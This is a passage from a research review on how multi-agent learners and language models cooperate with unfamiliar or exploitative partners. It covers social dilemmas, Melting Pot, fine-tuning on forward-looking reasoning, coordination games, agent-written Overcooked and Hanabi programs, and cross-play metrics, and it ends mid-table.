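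A clone can reciprocate if its demonstrators did so in the recordings, but it may need a great many recordings. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (2024) points out that an adaptive player's next move may depend on the whole history of the game, so the data needed for pure imitation grow exponentially with the game's length. The paper instead proposes that the agent imitate first, then commit to a strategy that gives the partner a reason to cooperate. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) describes the first phase as imitating only long enough to learn the partner's private type. The theory assumes partners who respond to such incentives and belong to a population whose members can cooperate with each other, so it doesn't cover people who defect regardless.

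### Meeting defectors

Three papers from 2026 pair cooperative agents with partners that try to exploit them. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees only its own reward. It estimates what an action is worth to its partner by evaluating the action as if the two had swapped places. The agent adds this estimate to the action's value for itself to get a cooperative policy, or subtracts it to get a hostile one.

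Morri and colleagues paired an agent that always used the cooperative policy with a selfish PPO learner in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and a lone defector got 4 while the cooperator got 0. The cooperative agent averaged 0.7 points and the learner 3.7. Two PPO learners earned 1 point each, so replacing one with the cooperative agent raised the pair's total from 2 to 4.4. This would look like a success judged by the total alone, but the cooperative agent earned less than the learner it replaced.

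An agent that switched between the two policies raised the total to 5.99 out of 6, but its partner was learning throughout. The experiment shows that punishment can teach a learner over many games, which is different from protecting an agent in its first game with a stranger.

Switching helped less in a two-player version of Clean Up. The pair's total was 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the always-cooperative one, compared with 14 for two PPO learners. The margins of error overlap. The switching agent often punished its partner by zapping it, which left the partner unable to act for five rounds, including to clean the river.

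Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, studied larger teams. Six agents share one unit of a resource at each of 100 steps, and each agent either claims it or yields. A lone claimer gets the whole unit. If several claim, a fraction $c$ is lost and they split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has received least. Savcı measures exploitation by the free-ride factor, which compares the defectors' share of everything received with their fair share:

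$$\rho = \frac{N}{n_{\text{def}}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{defectors}} u_i}{\sum_{i} u_i}$$

$N$ is the number of agents, $n_{\text{def}}$ the number of defectors and $u_i$ what agent $i$ has received. With one defector among six agents, a factor of 1 means the defector got a fair share, and a factor of 6 means it took everything.

One team, trained to maximise a welfare measure that gives most weight to the worst-off agent, learned to yield. This wasted nothing, but a lone defector took the entire resource ($\rho = 6$). A team trained by another fairness method learned always to claim. This limited a defector to its fair share, but the team lost the fraction $c$ at every step, even when all its members were cooperative.

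Savcı's own agents observe how often each player has claimed, and trained against a growing collection of defectors that had learned to exploit them. They wasted almost nothing when no defector was present. How well they resisted one depended on the kind of defector:

| Share lost when several claim | $\rho$ with a defector trained to exploit the team | $\rho$ with a defector that always claims |
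|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 70% | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 3.93 |

In the last row, the constant claimer took almost two thirds of the resource. When a fraction $c$ of each unit is wasted, a cooperator who competes with a lone defector gets $(1-c)/2$ of it. That is 0.35 at 30% waste but only 0.05 at 90%, where resisting is hardly worthwhile. The trained defector had learned to avoid punishment by holding back until the last quarter of the game, while the constant claimer ignored punishment. Testing with only the trained defector would have made the team look safe at every level of waste.

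The defence also transferred imperfectly to larger teams. At 90% waste, a policy trained in teams of six let a lone defector in a team of 24 take 8.8 times its fair share, because one defector among so many is hard to notice. The policy transferred well when larger teams had one defector for every six agents.

The third paper, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), studies agents that adapt to their partners during a game. Selfish learners played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy was defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The learners had to work out from the moves what kind of partner they had, and they came to cooperate with each other. Learners that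 trained without the fixed strategies, or were told who their partner was, ended up defecting against each other.

Learning to adapt also made the agents exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to find the best response to each fixed strategy, then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extorters trained together, their pressure on each other pushed both towards cooperation. A deployed agent is more like the frozen agent than like these two if its partners can keep learning and it cannot.

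*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes a similar asymmetry in the two-player Clean Up game. Agents trained to influence other agents' learning cooperated with each other but exploited simpler learners. Such agents would do well in cross-play among themselves but be bad partners for anyone less sophisticated.

None of these experiments used cooperative demonstrators. The results for Morri and colleagues' always-cooperative agent and Savcı's yielding team concern prosocial rewards, while Weis and colleagues' learners had only selfish rewards. An agent cloned from people who gave unconditionally would presumably be just as easy to exploit, but researchers would have to test such clones to find out.

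### Residents and visitors

Agapiou and colleagues use Melting Pot to test such questions across many games. Resident mode tests whether the trained agents' conventions still work when a few unfamiliar agents join them. In visitor mode, the trained agents are outnumbered and have to work out how the unfamiliar majority behaves.

In one visitor test, four trained agents join twelve hosts in a berry field. The visitors prefer red berries, and the hosts plant green ones. Berries ripen faster when more of the field is their colour, so the visitors do best by planting green too. Fitting in can also mean working alone. In a cooking scenario from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), each host tries to do every job itself, and the visitor should notice this and do the same.

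Agapiou and colleagues built some of the hosts for Clean Up as conditional cooperators, background players that clean only if others are cleaning. They trained a network to pursue separate goals, such as cleaning or eating, and wrote a rule that chooses between them. An agent that only eats gets no help from these hosts, but it may get a lot if it starts cleaning.

The researchers also trained prosocial versions of their agents, which were rewarded according to the group's average score. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. But in Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. They also did best in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that an agent good at all of Melting Pot would have to balance self-interest and prosociality depending on the situation.

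The main score, the trained agents' average reward, can hide exploitation. An average of 10 can mean that every agent earned 10, or that half of them earned 20 from the work of the other half, who earned nothing. The average also leaves out the background players, so visiting agents can raise it by reducing those players' rewards. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the background players' average reward and how unequal their rewards are.

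Papers usually rescale scores so that random play gets 0 and an agent trained on the test itself gets 1, which can also be misleading. In Coins, random play loses so many points that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate.

### Abilities behind the scores

Twenty-three teams took part in a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot, and the final round tested 26 entries on 51 unseen scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to infer from the results which prosocial abilities each entry had.

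Tešić and colleagues began with labels from the contest's organisers, which recorded whether each scenario involved each of 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Some demands, such as teaching and sanctioning, appeared in exactly the same scenarios, so their effects cannot be separated using these data. The researchers removed duplicates and any demand that was not associated with lower scores. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, convention-following, teaching, time pressure, being a visitor, and treating newcomers well.

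Next, they averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five games and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They then fitted a separate statistical model to each entry. The model assigns the entry an ability $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1 for each demand $j$, and a base chance $b$ that stands in for any demand the scenario does not make:

$$\text{expected score} = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario makes demand } j \\ b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

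Multiplying means that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. Fitting the model to the scores gives a range of plausible values for each ability. For example, one of Team 1's entries had a base chance of 0.82 and a reciprocity of 0.42. The model predicts that it will score $0.82^7 \approx 0.25$ in a scenario with no demands and about 0.13 in one that demands only reciprocity.

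Finally, Tešić and colleagues checked how well the models predicted scores left out of the fitting, and interpreted an entry's profile only if the predictions for that entry were reasonably good.

Higher-scoring entries did not consistently have stronger prosocial abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had clearly higher estimates for reciprocity and convention-following than some higher-scoring ones, and some were better with newcomers. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, meaning they did better when a scenario made none of these demands. Small differences in base chance can produce larger differences in score, because the model raises the base chance to a power of up to seven. In a scenario without demands, base chances of 0.85 and 0.78 correspond to scores of 0.32 and 0.18.

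The uncertainty varied greatly between abilities. For one Team 1 entry, the range containing 94% of the probability was 0.39 to 0.46 for reciprocity but 0.65 to 0.95 for forgiveness. For one Team 9 entry, the range for treating newcomers well was 0.30 to 0.91, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative. Few scenarios require some of these abilities, so there is little evidence to narrow the ranges.

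Even the narrow ranges should probably be wider, because the model treats up to 16 blocks of games from one scenario as separate pieces of evidence, although they share the same world and kinds of partner. The check on predictions has a related weakness. The researchers split the data by block, so the models had usually been trained on other games from the scenarios they were predicting.

The names of the abilities also overstate what was measured. A high reciprocity estimate means that an entry scored well in scenarios labelled as demanding reciprocity, but nobody checked whether it returned favours or punished defectors. The contest's winner used hand-written rules for particular worlds. Tešić and colleagues suspect that other leading teams also gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought little benefit. The base chances fit this suspicion, but they would look the same if those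 teams had built more competent agents. Recordings of what the agents did after a partner defected could help resolve this question.

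## Language models as cooperative partners

The agents in the previous sections learned a game by practising it or by training on recordings of it. A language model can play a game it has never practised by working from a written description of the rules, and its training data include many accounts of people cooperating. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, which can come from cooperative players.

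### Fine-tuning on reasoning that looks ahead

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, came close to training a language model on cooperative demonstrators. They began with seven open-weight models and four social dilemmas: a three-player public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, each player claims an amount of money, and whoever claims less gets a bonus while the other pays a penalty, so each has a reason to undercut the other. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds and wrote out their reasoning before every move. The researchers prompted them to aim for a high long-run total and told them that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another.

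Showing the models more past rounds made them less cooperative in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Google's Gemma-3-12B, for example, cooperated 51% of the time in the trust game when shown the last two rounds, but less than 10% of the time when shown the last 80. With a long history, a single defection and the retaliation that follows remain visible to the model for many rounds.

Liu and colleagues noticed that models that kept cooperating wrote more about the long term in their reasoning. To test whether such reasoning protects cooperation, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which had become less cooperative in all four games. The training examples came from reasoning that six models had written during the public goods game. Another language model graded 12,000 passages of this reasoning from 0 to 10 for foresight, coherence and how specifically they referred to the game's history.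 After removing low-graded passages and near-duplicates, the researchers had 1,751 left for training.

The training itself is behaviour cloning with words in place of moves. If passage $i$ consists of the words $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,T_i}$ and answers the prompt $x_i$, the model minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \frac{w_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

Dividing by $T_i$ keeps long passages from dominating. The weight $w_i$ is the grade for looking ahead times the grade for specificity, divided by 100, so a passage with grades of 9 and 7 counts 0.63 times as much as one with two 10s. The researchers did not select passages by their final move, but 98% of the forward-looking passages ended in cooperation.

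The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves when players could see the last 80 rounds.

| Model | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B (Meta) | 45.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Alibaba) | 97.9 | 100.0 | 8.0 | 98.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 53.0 | 100.0 | 35.3 | 9.5 |
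| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 4.0 | 100.0 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 5.2 | 20.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 50.3 | 85.3 | 16.6 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B after fine-tuning | 99.9 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 100.0 |

Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's cooperation by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points, although the examples came from only one of the four games, the public goods game. The model learned more than to repeat A0, the label for the cooperative move in those examples. In the traveller's dilemma, A0 is the lowest claim, so a model that repeated it would have undercut its partner every time. The trust game is weaker evidence that the model learned more than a label, because its cooperative move is also called A0.

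What the model did learn is less clear, because nearly all the examples contained forward-looking reasoning and ended in cooperation. It may have picked up the reasoning, the preference for cooperative moves, or both, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on passages that end in cooperation without forward-looking reasoning would help separate the two.

The other rows give reasons not to rank developers by how cooperative their models are. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated perfectly in three games and hardly at all in the fourth, and Meta's two models differed by 54 points in the public goods game. The instructions can also matter more than the developer. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 100% of the time when it didn't.

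### Copies as partners

Liu and colleagues report games only between copies of the fine-tuned model, not with other models, the original Mistral-7B or a program that defects. With an 80-round history, the copies cooperated almost perfectly in three of the games, so they had hardly any defections to respond to. An unconditional cooperator and a player that retaliates would look the same here, like the two pairs of demonstrators in the section on theory. The experiment is good evidence of transfer to new games, but it doesn't show how the model would treat a new partner or whether a selfish one could exploit it.

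In the traveller's dilemma, one or two of the eight runs collapsed into mutual undercutting at some history lengths. This hints that, at least in that game, whether the model makes high claims depends on what its partner does, and that it may not recover once undercutting begins.

The researchers did pair unlike players in a test with the original models, where one player could see two past rounds and another could see 80. In the trust game, a short-history Llama-4-Scout player cooperated 45% of the time with a partner like itself and 32% of the time with a long-history partner, which cooperated only 4% of the time. In a public goods group, a short-history GPT-OSS-20B player contributed 38% of the time while its two long-history partners contributed 5% of the time, so it earned less than they did.

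These players adjusted only partly to an uncooperative partner, and fine-tuning a model to keep cooperating could make it even easier to exploit. A simple test would be to pair the fine-tuned model with a constant defector and a tit-for-tat program, and report the model's own payoff in each case. Changing partners may also matter, since Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models cooperated less when their partners varied from round to round.

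### What ordinary fine-tuning does

Most commercial fine-tuning uses examples that have little to do with social dilemmas. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the same researchers, studied how this fine-tuning affects cooperation. They tested seven families of downloadable models, with three versions of each. The base version was trained only to predict text. The second was also trained on demonstrations, which here were general examples of following instructions rather than cooperative play. The third was trained further on people's preferences or on rewards. Copies of each version played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds under 84 payoff settings.

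In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of three players can give up some of their own payoff to benefit the other two. One column of the table shows the average change in cooperation, in percentage points, when players could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two. The other columns show average cooperation rates with the longer history, from the lowest to the highest of four payoff settings.

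| Version | Effect of longer history | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | about −1 | 57–60% | 53–54% |
| After demonstrations | about −8 | 34–43% | 13–16% |
| After preferences or rewards | about −11 | 31–42% | 9–12% |

Most of the extra sensitivity to history was already present after training on demonstrations. At each later stage, six of the seven families showed a larger drop than their base versions. Learning from demonstrations evidently doesn't make a model more cooperative by itself, and what the demonstrations contain probably matters a great deal. Neither study compares the two kinds of examples directly, but both include versions of Mistral-7B, so that model would be a natural place to start a comparison.

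Some of the decline in cooperation after ordinary fine-tuning may come from models starting to take the rules into account rather than becoming selfish. A base version that often picked its moves at random would cooperate about half the time, whatever the history or the payoffs. The base versions' cooperation rates in the table are fairly close to this and hardly change with the payoffs. Random choice can't explain everything, though, since the base versions volunteered 70% to 81% of the time in a game where one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group. The decline also has an exception in the traveller's dilemma, where the two later versions made higher, more cooperative claims than the base version.

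This design has the same limitation as the fine-tuning experiment. Every player is a copy of the same model, so replacing the model also replaces its partners, and a low cooperation rate can result from how the copies provoked each other. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave the different versions identical records of past play. The versions' choices then depended on whether the instructions described a final round or possible future rounds.

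### Conventions that seem natural

Partners who are willing to cooperate can still fail to coordinate when several conventions work equally well. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models' ability to coordinate in nine small games, most of which isolate a single coordination problem. They used the models in two ways. Text agents read a description of the situation and choose each move. Code agents read the rules once and write a program that can play either role. The researchers prompted both kinds to aim for a high score with independently developed partners.

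One of the games is the cat-and-dog game from the section on Overcooked and Hanabi. Alice can signal with a light, which scores 10 or −10, or remove the barrier for a guaranteed 5. She should remove the barrier when her partner is a stranger.

Text agents from different developers usually scored well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that it had no real reason to prefer either meaning of the light, but it chose "on" for the cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog because a light seemed like a warning. Some other models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so it carried no information.

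Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy led to worse results. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time when it wasn't told this and about 5% of the time when it was. It then always turned the light on. It seems to have relied on a convention that it did not consistently follow itself.

The code agents had the same trouble. These are their average scores in the cat-and-dog game:

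| Model that wrote the program | With its own copy | With other programs by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |

The figures in the middle column are imprecise because they come from only three pairs of programs per model, but Gemini's programs worked perfectly with each other and failed with everyone else's. Many programs used alphabetical order, matching "cat" with the light being on. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "off" meant the cat. Alphabetical order can also change with the language of the instructions, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

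Newer models did not reliably solve the problem as text agents. In the role of Alice, Claude Opus 5 removed the barrier 0% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 74% at its highest. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 6% and 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### Examples compared with written principles

Hayler and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to coordinate from demonstrations in their prompts. The demonstrations came from three other games. In one, which was much like cat-and-dog, players chose a safe option. In another, they established a convention over several rounds, and in the third, they took turns on a fragile bridge. For comparison, the researchers gave the models a short set of written principles. The main principle was to avoid any convention that an equally good one could replace.

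Four models played the cat-and-dog game in all 16 pairings of Alice and Bob, with five games per pairing. Calculated from the published scores, the average was 3.3 points without help, 4.3 with the demonstrations and 5.0 with the principles. With so few games, the gain from the demonstrations may be due to chance. The principles made the models reliable, with every pairing averaging exactly 5 points, while several pairings given the demonstrations still lost points to wrong guesses.

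A model had to work out which lesson from the demonstrations applied to the new game, whereas the principles stated the lesson outright. But the principles were too cautious for some games. In a ten-round game similar to cat-and-dog, players have time to agree on a convention and benefit from it. When GPT-5.2 played this game with a copy of itself, it averaged 83 points without the principles. With them, it took the safe option in every round, so it averaged only 50.

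### Programs that fit each other

Chirra and colleagues let newer models test and revise their programs. Each model worked for up to two hours with an ordinary coding tool. It had the rules of the game and could run its program against a copy, but it could not read the simulator's source code or use the internet. The researchers told each model that its score would depend on play with independently written partners and that a high self-play score was not the goal. Each model produced six programs in separate runs with differently worded prompts, and the finished programs played without further help from the model.

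Three pairs of kitchens in Overcooked V2 test different ways of sharing a recipe that only one cook can see. In the demonstration kitchens, that cook can show the recipe by putting ingredients into a shared pot. In the grounded kitchens, the other cook can press a button that reveals the recipe but deducts 5 points. In the test-time kitchens, the cooks must work out a signal during the game, using the response to each delivery as feedback. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so scores can be negative. The table shows inter-seed cross-play scores.

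| Kitchen | Self-play agents | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In Yokai with nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3, while the best earlier inter-seed score (between agents trained from different random seeds) was 4.8. When players had to remember the cards, earlier methods scored close to zero and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in a small sample of 25 games.

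The programs also cooperated with programs written by other models. Across the tested kitchens and versions of Yokai, these mixed pairs outscored the best earlier result for pairing separate runs of a single method. The two strongest models made the best pair. Some conventions still hindered cooperation. In the wide test-time kitchen, Claude Opus 5's programs averaged 209 points when paired with copies of themselves but 120 when paired with each other.

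The programs contain explicit rules for dealing with an unfamiliar partner. Some predict the partner's response, signal a convention, detect when the partner departs from it, and switch to another convention. In its notes, Claude Fable 5.1 described writing alternative partners to test whether its program could handle them. These partners resemble the varied practice partners in Fictitious Co-Play, except that the model had to devise the variations itself.

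### Why the two studies disagree

Hayler and colleagues had older models such as GPT-5.2 write each program in one go. To separate the effect of newer models from that of revision, Chirra and colleagues had three newer models write unrevised programs for ten versions of their games. GPT-6 Astra's unrevised programs beat the best earlier learning method in nine of the ten, so better models account for a good part of the improvement. Revision helped in 25 of 30 comparisons. In the simple demonstration kitchen, for instance, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's inter-seed score from 88 to 174.

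To benefit from the coding tool, the models needed to see how their programs performed, even though they could test them only against partners they had written or copied themselves. The first programs they submitted with the tool, before receiving any results, beat the unrevised ones in only eight of the 30 comparisons.

The games differ too. In cat-and-dog, Alice has one move and can't correct a misunderstanding, whereas a cook can watch the other player and try again. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested in both studies, usually gambled on the light as a text agent, but its revised programs for the wide test-time kitchen averaged 202 points with each other. Evidently, a model can write a robust program and still choose badly in a single move. Running the newer coding agents on the nine small games would show how much of the earlier failure remains.

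The instructions also mattered. When the researchers told the same models to maximise the self-play score instead, the stronger models scored higher in self-play but had a wider gap between self-play and inter-seed cross-play. More capable models are therefore also better at finding private conventions, and they use them unless asked to be compatible with strangers.

### A program as demonstrator

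In Hanabi, people often agree on conventions before they play. Chirra and colleagues gave some models the written guide to the first level of the H-group conventions, including worked examples, and asked them to write programs compatible with other players who had read it. They tested the programs with Dizdarević and colleagues' human proxies and with the community-built bot that follows these conventions.

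They also built a hybrid. Programs find it hard to keep track of everything that a long game of Hanabi implies about the hidden cards, while a neural network with a memory can learn to do this over billions of moves. The hybrid is such a network. It trains by self-play with an added penalty for departing from the program's choices:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SP}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{code}} \mid \tau)\big]$$

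Here $L_{\text{SP}}$ is the self-play loss, which falls as the score rises, $a_{\text{code}}$ is the move the program would make after the history $\tau$, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The program is the demonstrator, and the penalty steers learning towards one convention, as the bonus does in Lerer and Peysakhovich's augmented self-play. Their method used a fixed set of observations, whereas this program can supply a move for any situation the learner reaches. This removes the main weakness of cloning from recordings, much as DAgger does.

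| Agent | Own copy | Other runs | Human proxies | Convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's program, no guide | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra's program, with guide | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid based on it | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, no guide | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, with guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
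| Hybrid based on it | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The guide raised scores with the bot by 5 to 8 points. It made little difference with the human proxies, and Claude Fable 5.1's score fell slightly, possibly by chance. The guide may have helped less with the proxies because the people behind them combined conventions from several levels, while the guide covers only the first.

Both hybrids scored higher than their demonstrators with every kind of partner. They also scored higher with the bot than the bot does with a copy of itself (21.05). Neither the proxies nor the bot took part in training, so this is among the clearest cases in which training on a cooperative demonstrator transfers to unfamiliar partners. But the test partners came from the same tradition of conventions as the guide, so they were not completely unfamiliar. Chirra and colleagues did not test the hybrids with live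 people, and the scores don't show how well the hybrids would play with a group that uses different conventions.

The advantage over the demonstrator also shrank in larger teams. With the bot as partner, the hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra scored 22.91 in three-player games and the program scored 22.72. In five-player games, the program led 20.91 to 20.03.

The written guide helped GPT-6 Astra's programs use a technique called the finesse. In a three-player game, one player hints at a card that isn't yet playable. The next player infers that they hold the card that must be played before it, and plays that card without having received a hint about it. The programs completed a finesse in 32% of opportunities when the model had the guide and never when it didn't. The bot did so in 48%. Apparently, the programs needed more than sensible play to use the technique.

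### Human text as a shared source of conventions

Two language models from different developers have probably trained on much of the same text, so they can arrive at a shared convention without any contact. This is harder for agents that learn a game from scratch. In one of Hayler and colleagues' card games, a safe choice earns 8 points, while two equally good conventions earn 10 if both players use the same one. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5, because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. In a version where the best plan requires the opposite matching, the average was only 6.5.

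Text agents can also infer meaning as people do. In another game, a player points out a card in the partner's hand by showing one of their own. If none of their cards resembles the target, a person may show one that clearly doesn't match any of the partner's other cards. Text agents used the same reasoning and matched human scores. Code agents did poorly because they mostly relied on sorting the cards or numbering their positions.

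A shared background makes a good cross-play score harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues' strict definition of zero-shot coordination rules out any record of how the partner plays, but a language model's training data may contain published strategies or even solutions to the test games. Chirra and colleagues quizzed their models about the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens or explain what made them difficult. The Claude models named all six, but no model could draw one exactly. GPT-6 Astra still didn't do much worse than Claude Fable 5.1, which suggests that memory wasn't the main reason for the high scores.

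The researchers also designed two new kitchens. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 points there in inter-seed cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play agents. However, the self-play agents scored 90 in the first kitchen when paired with their own copies, higher than any of the programs.

These checks make plain memorisation unlikely, though a model can use something from its training data without being able to recite it. The models earned 83% to 89% of the points on questions about Hanabi's H-group conventions, but only 42% to 75% on applying them to examples. Prior knowledge probably helped the models in Hanabi, even without the guide.

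The checks also do not settle whether the programs work well together because they are robust or because the language models that wrote them share assumptions. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, all the partners were programs written by language models. Chirra and colleagues point out that people also rely on a common understanding when they coordinate with strangers. That is a fair reply if the programs share the understanding that people have, but only games with people or with agents built with other methods could establish this.

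### Joint work between agents

The agents in these games can communicate only through their moves, while agents at work can usually send each other messages. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gave pairs of language models a maze to solve together, with each model seeing only part of the map. Many models that solved mazes well alone did much worse in pairs, even when paired with copies of themselves. Small models that had learned from larger ones sometimes failed almost completely. Results often improved when the stronger model started the conversation.

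*CooperBench* (2026) tested a more practical kind of teamwork. Two coding agents each had to add a different feature to the same software, and the features could clash if the agents didn't coordinate. Success rates were about 30% lower on average than when one agent added both features. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke commitments and misjudged what their partner would do. Some of these failures resemble those in cat-and-dog, where a model assumed an agreement that didn't exist, although the agents in *CooperBench* could have messaged each other to check.

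Both benchmarks tested models from 2025, and newer ones can work together on a far larger scale. Chirra and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics, in which about 10,000 agents worked together on a solution. But one developer built that team, and its members presumably shared a model and a way of working, so the example is stronger evidence about cooperation among copies than among strangers. Repeating the maze and coding tasks with current models from different developers, and comparing mixed pairs with pairs of copies, would help show whether models cooperate as well with strangers as with copies.

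## How transfer is measured and whether the tests agree

In Hanabi, the choice of test partner can change which training method comes out ahead. Chirra and colleagues compared several methods that use no human data. One is plain self-play, the method behind the ladder in the opening section. Another, entropy-regularised self-play, also rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its choices, which discourages arbitrary habits. A third is off-belief learning at level 4. These are the average scores out of 25, with lost games counted as zero:

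| Method | Own copy | Other runs | Human proxies | Convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Entropy-regularised self-play | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |

Plain self-play scores highest in the first column, and entropy-regularised self-play scores highest in the second. With human proxies, off-belief learning leads by about six points. Entropy-regularised self-play comes last, though its gap to plain self-play is small enough that it could be due to chance. All three methods fail with the bot, scoring no more than a quarter of the 21.05 that the bot gets with a copy of itself.

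Agents trained with entropy regularisation do well in inter-seed cross-play, playing almost as well with agents from separate training runs as with copies of themselves. But the runs converge on ways of playing that the human proxies don't share. Replacing an agent's copy with an agent from another run lowers the score by 0.05 points, while replacing it with a human proxy lowers the score by 12.84. For off-belief learning, the losses are 0.36 and 4.42 points.

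Chirra and colleagues also tested a second version of off-belief learning, with a different learning algorithm and six levels instead of four. Its inter-seed score was higher than the first version's (24.32), but it scored 14.92 with the human-like proxies, almost five points lower than the first version.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

Researchers often put cross-play scores in a matrix, with one row and one column per agent. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the scores of mixed pairs. Most papers then report the average of the mixed pairs, which hides how much scores vary between pairs.

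Suppose four agents play the ten-round left-right game, and two always go left while two always go right. Each scores 10 with its own copy, 10 with one of the others and 0 with the remaining two, so the cross-play average is 3.3. Four agents that toss a coin every round average 5 with every partner. The coin-tossers have the higher average, but the matrix of pairwise scores for the first four agents contains two blocks of perfect scores. This shows that their average is low because they follow two incompatible conventions, not because they play badly.

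Inter-seed cross-play also pairs agents that are unusually alike, because they come from one program. Two teams working from the same published description would fill in the details differently. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) paired agents whose implementations differed in such details. All were trained with Other-Play, a method that uses a game's symmetries to discourage arbitrary conventions. The ordinary inter-seed test was a reasonable guide to this stricter one. But because all the partners used Other-Play, the result doesn't help explain the gap between the second and third columns of the Hanabi table.

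### Scores relative to the best possible

A low score can mean that the agent is bad or that its partner is weak. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, therefore divide the agent's score with each test partner $\pi_k$ by the score of a best response to that partner:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi) = \underset{k}{\text{average}}\ \frac{J(\pi, \pi_k)}{J(\text{BR}(\pi_k), \pi_k)}$$

They call this best-response proximity. For a single partner it is the same ratio as the efficiency that Sriraman and colleagues used for partners who know few conventions. An invented case shows how it can reverse a ranking:

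| Agent | With a strong partner (best possible 200) | With a weak partner (best possible 60) | Average score | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 54 | 87 | 0.75 |
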